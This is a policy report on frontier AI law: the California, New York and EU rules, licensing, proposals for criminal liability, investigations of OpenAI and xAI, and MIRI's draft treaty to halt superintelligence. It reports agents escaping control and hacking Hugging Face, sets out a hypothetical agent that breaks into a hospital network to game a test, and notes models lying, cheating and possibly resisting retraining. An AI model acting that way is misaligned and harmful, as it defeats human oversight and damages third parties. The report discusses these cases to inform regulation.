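California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Under the statute, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without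 meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control.

Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries matter because a model can do harm before its release. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. It follows much of the California report's advice on disclosure, incidents and whistleblowers, but does not require an independent evaluation.

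New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The amended Act gives developers less time to report an incident than California's does, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
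|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue |
| Main duties | Notify, test, reduce risks, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models and internal use | Publish and follow a safety framework; report to the new office |
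| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general |
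| Start | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The maximum fines differ enormously, and it is unclear whether any of them would deter a rich company. None of the three laws requires a developer to get government approval before training or releasing a model.

### Permission before training or release

Mark and Scher consider a stricter system, approval regulation, in which a company must show that a model is safe before training it, publishing its weights or offering it to customers. They borrow from three American agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from the laboratory through human trials and monitors it once it is on the market. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one approval to build a reactor and another to operate it,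 as well as built-in protection against accidents. A comparable rule for AI might require developers to disconnect a model from the internet during risky work and to stop anyone from copying it out of their systems.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects milder rules to develop into a requirement for government approval of training runs. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run. Later they would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants already do. Eventually regulators could refuse permission, as they can for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. They could also block the release of a finished model until independent testers were satisfied. Governments could deny advanced chips to any company that did not cooperate.

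Belfield thinks rules on frontier training runs would impose a light burden because only a few companies can carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year. But these rules would miss the experiments and other preparation that make up most of development. A check at release would also come too late if thieves had already copied the model or it had escaped during internal testing.

The approving agency would have to decide how safe is safe enough. A drug regulator can rely on clinical trials and agreed statistics, but AI developers look for dangerous behaviour mainly by red-teaming, or attacking their own models. Hadfield notes that the methods change with each generation of models. Governments have not been able to specify how to run such tests or what result would count as a pass.

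### Registers and private regulators

Hadfield would begin more modestly, with a national register of frontier models, which she proposed in 2023 with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would disclose how many parameters a model had, how much compute and data they had used, where the data came from, which tests they had run and what they knew about the dangers. Models would not have to meet any standard. The government would keep the information confidential, and the officials running the register would gain the expertise to write better rules later.

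Customers would help to enforce the register. Businesses that buy AI services would have to check that the model was registered, just as employers already face penalties if they fail to check that a new employee may legally work in the country. If one developer reported a dangerous capability that its competitors had not tested for, officials could suspend the competitors' registrations, and customers would be legally required to stop using those models. A suspension would not stop a criminal who had downloaded a copy. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that runs a downloaded model on its own computers should have to check.

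She also wants a register of AI agents. Suppose an agent setting up an online shop orders $40,000 of furniture and never pays. The furniture maker cannot sue until it knows who sent the agent. Companies must already give the state an address where claimants can serve legal papers, and a register would provide one for agents. If legislators later allowed agents to own property and be sued themselves, the register would also record what each one owned.

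Her most ambitious proposal, developed with Jack Clark of Anthropic, is a market in regulation. The government would set a required outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing methods do. Private firms would compete for licences to turn that outcome into tests and technical requirements. Each developer would have to hire one of these firms and meet its requirements, and the government would cancel the licence of any firm whose clients failed to achieve the outcome.

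The market is meant to make up for the government's lack of expertise, since private regulators could raise capital, pay for research and invent better tests. Finance has a similar private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. But it has no competitors, and Hadfield considers competition essential.

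A developer that chooses its own regulator may choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they were selling, and the agencies gave top marks to securities that later collapsed. Hadfield answers that a lenient regulatory firm would lose its licence and all its business. That threat works well when officials can observe the outcome, as they can with accidents involving self-driving cars, but less well for catastrophes, because a poor regulator and a good one may both go ten years without a biological attack. Officials would have to judge the quality of the tests to tell the two apart, and they would need much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

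Ordinary inspection has the same problem on a larger scale. Someone in the agency must read the reports, question the companies and recognise misleading answers. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling compulsory reports of cyber incidents will cost the American agency responsible billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be greater. The EU can hire outside experts to evaluate a particular model, but they are less help with the routine work of noticing which models to evaluate.

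### Thresholds that go out of date

A compute threshold is easy to apply, because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but it soon becomes outdated. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Belfield's figures, twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. The California report puts the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training run would grow from GPT-4's size to the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 14 months, and to roughly 1,000 times GPT-4's size in five years. A rule written for a handful of companies would then cover many models that were no longer near the frontier.

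Rules can also become too narrow. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, and models increasingly improve by using more compute when they answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. A model could therefore become dangerous without ever crossing a training-compute threshold. California's heaviest duties also depend on revenue, so a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would avoid them however large its training runs.

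Legislators can partly fix this by letting officials update the numbers. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new Act. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. Bommasani and colleagues add that the measure should fit the purpose of the rule. If a state wants to spare small companies, it can count employees. If it is worried about cyberattacks, it can test how well a model finds flaws in software. Such tests measure the risk more directly than a count of operations does, but their results are available only after training. A legislature could therefore use compute to decide who must take precautions during training and test results to decide what may be released.

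### From safe outcomes to careful procedure

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. New York's legislature passed a prohibition similar to SB 1047's in June 2025, with fines of up to $30 million, but later amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. In the EU, developers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a formal standard exists, according to the text of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute. Most of the relevant companies have signed the code.

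These changes leave companies to decide much of what counts as acceptable danger. A developer can comply with a large part of SB 53 by faithfully following a weak plan. Hadfield calls this a democratic deficit, because a private company sets the level of risk for everyone else. Reed and colleagues add that procedures for managing risk work only if someone can foresee what might go wrong, and the behaviour of autonomous AI is hard to foresee. A regulator judging whether a company took sensible precautions against foreseeable dangers faces nearly the same question as a jury in a negligence case.

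Defenders of procedural rules reply that nobody yet knows enough to write stricter ones. President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, told developers to share the results of red-team tests but did not specify the tests. Bommasani and colleagues see disclosure as a way to gather the evidence that stricter rules will need. They also expect published plans to put pressure on companies, because competitors, journalists and customers can compare the plans.

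Procedural rules also let the state punish a company for lying about what it found, even if nobody has been hurt. But a developer can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. The European Commission could then seek to have the model withdrawn, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act give California and New York no such power.

### What the US Constitution allows

In the United States, stricter rules would also have to survive legal challenges. Mark and Scher examine two policies, approval regulation and classifying AI research the way the government classifies nuclear secrets. They expect challenges under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment.

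The First Amendment protects speech, and some software counts as speech. In the 1990s the researcher Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. The courts sided with him because programmers use source code to communicate ideas, although the appeals court did not extend this to object code, which only a machine reads. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, since engineers write and discuss them, but probably not a model's weights, which are up to trillions of numbers that nobody uses to express anything. They think it protects text a person produces with a model as that person's own speech. None of this is settled, because the Supreme Court has not ruled on software or the output of language models.

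Classifying research would be the hardest policy to defend. Courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In 1971, the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers because it did not show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979, a federal judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. But the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

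The judge in the hydrogen bomb case knew what the weapon could do. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had caused no comparable destruction, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction. Supporters of the argument from irreversibility want to act before there is proof, but a court would demand something close to proof before it let the government silence researchers. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gives government lawyers a real incident to cite, but it falls far short of the damage the test describes.

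Licensing a model's release has better prospects. Courts allow licensing schemes that affect speech if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, the applicant can appeal to a judge, and the government must justify a refusal. Courts are also more lenient towards rules that don't depend on the content of the speech. Judges have upheld restrictions on software for making untraceable guns and for simulating nuclear reactions, mainly because of what the software did. A test for whether a model tries to escape human control might qualify for the same treatment.

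A rule against instructions for making bioweapons would restrict speech based on its content, so it would have to be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could meet that test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid even training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher suspect that some judges would find loss of control over AI too abstract to justify a similar restriction.

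The disclosure laws in California and New York raise a different legal question because they compel companies to speak. According to Bommasani and colleagues, courts are more likely to accept such a requirement if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is not excessive. Courts should readily accept a requirement to report the number of operations used to train a model, but they are less certain to accept one to report the developer's opinion about the chance of a catastrophe.

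Administrative law is the main obstacle to federal licensing. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their powers. Mark and Scher find no agency with authority to license frontier models. They doubt that a president could rely on the Defense Production Act, which exists to secure supplies for national defence, so Congress would have to pass a new law.

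Even with that authority, the agency would be slow. Two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and a 60-day public comment period can take 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Getting permission to collect the same information from ten or more companies takes another 208 days of preparation and a review of up to 60 days. New models could make a test obsolete before companies had to take it. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from most of these steps. Courts would still strike down arbitrary rules, so the agency would have to explain and support each change to its tests.

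The Fourteenth Amendment, which requires states to provide due process and equal protection, seems to be the least serious constitutional obstacle to licensing AI development. The Constitution places similar limits on the federal government. No company has a fundamental right to develop AI, but a licence can become property that the state may not take away without a fair procedure. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. An AI developer could probably demand a hearing too, except in an emergency, just as officials may seize diseased food without first holding a hearing. Licences that expire after a fixed period would limit what a developer could claim to own. Equal protection would matter only if regulators singled out a company for no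 rational reason, and they could guard against that by recording why they refused each licence.

Mark and Scher conclude that approval regulation can survive a court challenge if Congress clearly authorises it, the standards are precise and developers can appeal. A narrow classification scheme might survive for research that poses an immediate and irreparable danger, but a general ban on publishing AI research probably would not. They leave open whether the government would have to compensate a company that had spent billions of dollars on a model it could not release.

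## The case for criminal penalties

California can fine a developer at most $1 million for breaking SB 53, roughly what OpenAI planned to spend on computing power every ten minutes in 2026. Supporters of criminal penalties doubt that even much larger fines would restrain such a company. They want courts to be able to convict developers and, in some cases, send executives to prison.

Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, sets out a detailed version of this view in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026). Slabe sympathises with Weil's case for strict liability where the main aim is to compensate victims. But victims do not always sue, and a prosecutor can bring a case even if the victim would rather not. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face formed a partnership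 with OpenAI to repair the damage. That was a sensible choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry, but as a result no court examined what OpenAI had done.

Slabe also argues that damages only move money between two parties, whereas a conviction publicly condemns the company and can harm its officers' careers. After a conviction, a court can order the company to withdraw a model or disable one of its capabilities. It can also put the company on probation and make it run a compliance programme under supervision. A rich company cannot simply pay to avoid such orders.

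Civil courts can also restrain companies. In a civil case, Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. Criminal law mainly adds public condemnation, probation and the threat of prison.

### Why ordinary criminal law fits badly

Most serious crimes require both a wrongful act and a guilty mind. Under most American criminal statutes, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the conduct criminal, according to *Artificial Guilt?*, a Just Security guide for lawyers. Someone who deliberately avoided learning those facts can count as having known them.

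A company has no mind, so courts usually look for a guilty person inside it. American courts apply *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), which makes a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit. English law is narrower and requires the offender to be a senior manager acting within their authority. If a junior clerk falsifies an invoice to win a contract, the employer can be guilty of the clerk's fraud in America but generally not in England.

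An AI agent is neither an employee nor a manager, and the law does not recognise it as having a mind. If an agent breaks into a computer and nobody at the company meant it to, there may be no one to convict of hacking.

Prosecutors can sometimes charge recklessness instead, meaning that someone knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, alleging that executives knew the car was flawed and did not fix it because they wanted to save money. The jury acquitted Ford. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company testing the car, but they charged the backup driver, who was distracted by a streaming device.

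Recklessness is easier to prove when the defendant has ignored repeated warnings. In *People v. Knoller*, a California jury convicted a woman of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had threatened or attacked people and other dogs about 30 times, and she had admitted she was not strong enough to control them. The events of 2026 may make recklessness easier to prove against AI developers. OpenAI called the July intrusion a "warning shot", so a developer that later lost control of an agent in a similar way would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger.

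### Two ways to repair the law

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would extend *respondeat superior* to software. As Slabe describes the proposal, if a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct would count as the company's own. Courts would infer a guilty mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Existing crimes could then apply to companies that use AI, without a new offence for each kind of harm.

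Slabe would instead create a failure-to-prevent offence, under which an organisation is guilty if it lacked reasonable procedures to stop a specified harm. Britain already has such offences for bribery, tax evasion and fraud. His model is the fraud offence, section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, the prosecution must prove that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

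For AI, the prosecution would have to prove two elements:

1. The conduct of an AI system caused harm above a threshold set in the statute. What the system knew or intended would not matter.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include using it inside the company as well as releasing it to the public.

The company would have a defence if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

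Slabe reverses the burden of proof on precautions because the company holds the evidence. Under section 199, the organisation must prove its defence on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). Suppose jurors think there is a 40 percent chance that a developer's precautions were reasonable. They would have to convict if the developer had to prove that its precautions were reasonable, but acquit if the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were not.

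The reversal also weakens the incentive to avoid looking for dangers, because a company that ran no safety tests would have little evidence to show the jury. But a developer would still have reason to fear a test that found a problem it did not want to fix.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to raise its score on a test of medical knowledge. The agent breaks into a hospital's network to look for the answers and disables the pharmacy system for two days, causing $30 million of harm. Nobody told it to break in, but it had tried to get past the developer's own network barriers 40 times in earlier runs, and an engineer had reported the attempts. Managers had postponed the repair to launch a product on time.

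Under ordinary law, a hacking charge would probably fail because no employee intended the break-in. The prosecutor could look for an offence that requires only recklessness and use the engineer's report as evidence.

Under Diamantis's proposal, the break-in would count as the developer's own act, and the 40 earlier attempts would help the court infer intent. The developer could be guilty of hacking whether or not it had postponed the repair. Under Slabe's proposal, the prosecutor would not need to prove intent, and the verdict would depend on whether the developer could justify postponing the repair. The table shows how the likely outcomes change with the facts, assuming the statute sets the threshold at $10 million.

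| Facts | Diamantis's proposal | Slabe's offence |
|---|---|---|
| The case as described | Probably guilty, since the earlier attempts suggest intent | Probably guilty, since the developer put off the repair |
| The developer made the repair at once and hired experts to test it, but the agent found a flaw that nobody knew about | Probably guilty, since precautions do not affect guilt | Probably not guilty |
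| The agent had never tried to break out before | Uncertain, since there is no pattern | Depends on the developer's precautions |
| The agent copied the answers and did only $50,000 of harm | Probably guilty | Not guilty, since the harm is below the threshold |

Slabe prefers the offence he proposes partly because it takes precautions into account and partly because a pattern of AI conduct may be hard to prove. His proposal would also spare prosecutors from having to fit an AI system's behaviour into a crime that legislators defined with people in mind.

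The threshold is a weakness, however. Slabe says the damage from the July intrusion was contained, so his proposed offence might not cover the incident that prompted it. A legislature could set a very low threshold or make near misses a crime, but it would then have to decide which of the many failures in testing deserve prosecution.

Slabe's second element leaves another gap. If the hospital's attacker had been an agent run by a software firm on someone else's model, the firm would have deployed the system without developing it. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on an internet forum, would instead hold whoever runs a model responsible for its actions as if they had acted themselves. That would cover the software firm, but not a developer that published a dangerous model for others to run.

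### Why Slabe rejects strict criminal liability

The rule proposed in the forum post would apply to criminal as well as civil law, and courts would convict companies no matter how careful they had been. A critic in the comments objected that when a dog bites someone, the owner should pay the victim's medical bills, but it would be absurd to treat the owner as having bitten the victim.

Slabe's reasons are similar. He accepts strict liability for breaches such as missing a reporting deadline, but notes that the US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory crimes with modest penalties. A conviction would carry less condemnation if courts also convicted companies that could prove they had done everything right. Convicting them might also discourage useful work. Transporting nuclear waste serves a single purpose, so deterring some of it does society little harm,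 whereas AI has a very wide range of benefits.

### Prison for executives

Companies can be fined or put on probation, but only people can go to prison. The US Supreme Court has twice upheld convictions of senior officers for violations that their employees committed. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the defendant ran a company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the defendant was the president of a supermarket chain that had rats in one of its warehouses.

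Prosecutors in such cases have to prove that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. They do not have to prove that he took part in it or knew about it. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

An AI executive might try that defence by arguing that nobody knows how to make a frontier model reliable. The prosecutor could answer that the executive had the power not to run it. But both cases arose under a federal food and drug statute, and no comparable statute covers AI. Park's punishment was also light, a fine of $250.

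Legislatures usually require more fault for crimes that carry long sentences. Slabe helped to introduce workplace manslaughter offences in Australia under which company officers face up to 25 years in prison, but only if negligence caused a death. Congress has made it a crime to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024 centred on that failure. A similar AI offence could punish an executive who knew that a model's safeguards were inadequate and left them that way.

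### Criminal investigations and civil suits

Florida has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and sued the company. The investigation began in April 2026 and initially concerned a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that the accused gunman had asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busy, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Uthmeier later widened the investigation to include the killing of two University of South Florida students. The suspect in that case allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbours could hear a gunshot.

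Florida's theory is that anyone who aids or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Attorney General James Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). Prosecutors have subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on users who threaten violence and on reporting crimes to the police, as well as lists of its managers and of the staff who work on ChatGPT. Those documents could help them identify someone who knew about the danger.

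Knowing about a crime would probably not be enough to convict someone of aiding it, because American prosecutors generally have to prove that the defendant wanted the crime to succeed. Just Security illustrates the difference with two federal cases. Staff at the website Backpage edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. Two Backpage officers pleaded guilty and juries convicted three more. FedEx kept shipping drugs for online pharmacies after officials had warned it that some of them were breaking the law, but it treated them like its other customers. Prosecutors dropped the case against FedEx four days into the trial.

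OpenAI looks more like FedEx. It offers ChatGPT to the public for many lawful purposes, and Florida has published no evidence that OpenAI designed it for killers. The answers the gunman allegedly received were more specific to his plan than a delivery service is to a pharmacy's business, but no employee wrote them. According to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026), OpenAI says that its models repeatedly urged the people involved in two shootings to seek help and that it cooperated with the police in both cases.

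Florida's civil suit followed on 1 June, after the two shootings. It accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and failing to protect minors. OpenAI could lose the suit without anyone having committed a crime. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). This request is also civil, because it is part of the June suit (News Service of Florida, 2026, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*).

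France is conducting a criminal investigation of Elon Musk's companies. In May 2026, the Paris prosecutor put investigating judges in charge of it and asked them to place Musk, his social network X, its former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and the AI developer xAI under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The inquiry began with X's algorithms and data. It now covers sexual deepfakes made by xAI's chatbot Grok, as well as suspected complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material. Musk denied the initial accusations and called the investigation politically motivated.

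| Authority | Target | Subject | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, April 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT's alleged role in killings | Criminal investigation |
| Florida, June 2026 | OpenAI and Altman | Safety claims and risks to minors | Civil suit |
| Paris, judges in charge since May 2026 | X, xAI, Musk and Yaccarino | X's algorithms and data, Grok's deepfakes | Criminal investigation |
| Alabama, August 2026 | OpenAI | Subpoena after the July intrusion | Civil, under consumer-protection law |

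California's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*), as has Delaware's Department of Justice (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Both offices handle civil and criminal matters, and a subpoena can lead to either kind of case. No prosecutor appears to have charged a frontier developer or its executives with an AI-related crime by early December 2026, apart from cases about smuggled chips.

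### Bills that would create new crimes

Uthmeier has also proposed a new criminal law. In September 2026 he called for penalties against companies whose AI systems take part in crimes, including any company with practical control over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Courts could impose fines, order payments to victims, appoint a monitor or suspend the company's activity in Florida, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The legislature will not consider the idea before March 2027 unless the governor or legislators call a special session.

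The proposal's effect depends on what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier's office did not specify this. If prosecutors had to prove that a manager wanted the crime to happen, the law would add little to the existing rules on aiding crimes. If they had to prove nothing about the company's state of mind or its precautions, the law would impose strict criminal liability. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier acknowledged the state "can't lock up a company behind bars" and said his office was examining what executives knew.

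A federal bill would go further and make some AI development a crime in itself. Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). People who tried to break or evade these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. His office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* compares this to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the bill calls the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk explains is a court case that would force the company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

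A ban on development largely avoids the problem of the guilty mind, because people start a large training run deliberately and a prosecutor does not have to attribute intentions to software. It would be harder to show that the developers knew the system they were building fell within the ban. The sponsors' summary does not specify a mental element, but it refers to people who "attempt" to break the rules, and American criminal law normally requires intent for an attempt.

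### Objections

Slabe agrees that failure-to-prevent offences rarely produce convictions. He says they are meant to change how companies behave, and that a developer would take better precautions if it knew it might have to prove in court that it had taken them. But Becker's model implies that a small chance of conviction deters a company only if the punishment is very large. Slabe's reply depends on these offences improving companies' procedures, but he gives no evidence that the British ones have done so.

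Other critics doubt that prosecutors would use even a broad power. A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that the Justice Department's guidelines discourage it from prosecuting a company over a single employee's misconduct, so treating an AI agent as an employee might change little. Another replied that a human employee could be prosecuted and would lose access to the company's computers, whereas the model keeps running. Some participants therefore wanted courts to temporarily ban an offending model and closely related ones. A ban would also hurt innocent businesses that had built products on the model, as would Slabe's withdrawal orders.

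Even if the company has to prove its precautions, the prosecutor in the hospital case would still have to show beyond reasonable doubt that the developer's agent caused the damage. It would be even harder to prove that a chatbot materially assisted a killer who could have found the same facts with a search engine. Making the company prove its precautions is probably constitutional in the United States if the statute treats them as a defence and the prosecution still has to prove every element of the crime. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a state to make a murder defendant prove a defence that would have reduced the crime to manslaughter.

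The threat of prison could also drive researchers abroad, since people can move more easily than data centres. A country could apply its law to any developer whose system causes harm there, but it may struggle to bring the accused to court. Musk, for example, did not appear when French prosecutors summoned him for questioning in April 2026. French judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing him under formal investigation, but the warrant alone would not ensure that he appears in court. MeriTalk reports that the Sanders bill would seek international agreements and use export controls to stop other countries from developing superintelligence. Without such cooperation, a strict national law might push some dangerous work to places where fewer people could inspect it.

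Criminal penalties might also deter careful companies from useful work. Slabe replies that a responsible developer would have little to worry about, because it could prove it took reasonable precautions. But experts do not agree on which precautions make a frontier model safe, and a developer would find out only after the harm whether a jury considered its precautions sufficient. It might withdraw a useful medical tool to avoid that uncertainty. The British government published guidance on reasonable fraud-prevention procedures before section 199 took effect. A government that wanted to do the same for AI would first have to work out which precautions to recommend.

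## The case for an enforced halt

Damages, fines and prison sentences come after the harm and require working courts. Weil admits that a bad enough catastrophe might leave none. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building it with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction.

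*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team, argues that superintelligence would be very dangerous because a model's goals emerge from training and engineers cannot correct them by hand. Current models already lie to users and cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts. Developers can retrain these models, but a superintelligent one might be able to stop them.

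A halt could be justified even if Yudkowsky and Soares are much too confident. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify one, because governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The survey answers are opinions about an event nobody has observed, as are the probabilities Weil would ask juries to estimate.

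### What the agreement would ban

Article I of the draft forbids member states to develop superintelligence or let anyone within their borders do so. That rule would be hard to apply alone, because nobody knows how much more progress would produce a superintelligence. Article II therefore requires members to presume that any developer who exceeds the agreed training limits without authorisation was trying to build one. Inspectors would only have to count operations, whereas a prosecutor under the Sanders bill might have to prove what the developers knew about their system.

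Article IV limits training and Article V limits unsupervised chips.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approved methods only, with written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Illegal |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Illegal |
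| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in a declared facility open to inspectors |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many operations as the ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could retrain them extensively or build larger successors. Officials could make exceptions for safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars.

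A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that would be legal without supervision, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own one. It could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Its owner could therefore run small experiments, but a banned training run would be impractically slow.

### Who would inspect

Article III puts an Executive Council in charge. The United States and China would be its first members, each with a veto. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, review training runs and propose new limits. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change the limits immediately for up to 30 days.

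Members would have 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and continue using them for permitted work. Article VI would put chip factories under supervision and block almost all sales of AI chips to countries outside the agreement. Under Article VII, inspectors would check what the chips were doing, and operators would have to switch off any whose use inspectors could not verify. Article XIII would let the technical body test new models and adjust the limits if small models become too capable.

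Article X provides for challenge inspections, which would require a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers to watch the other. Members would offer whistleblowers protection and asylum.

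### Restrictions on research

Training limits would not hold for long if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a cluster that nobody has to declare could do that in a week. A single advance can bring a larger reduction than the yearly average. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold.

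Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training across scattered clusters, and into better AI chips and ways of making them. Officials would allow some of this work under supervision and prohibit the rest. Members could not let anyone fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

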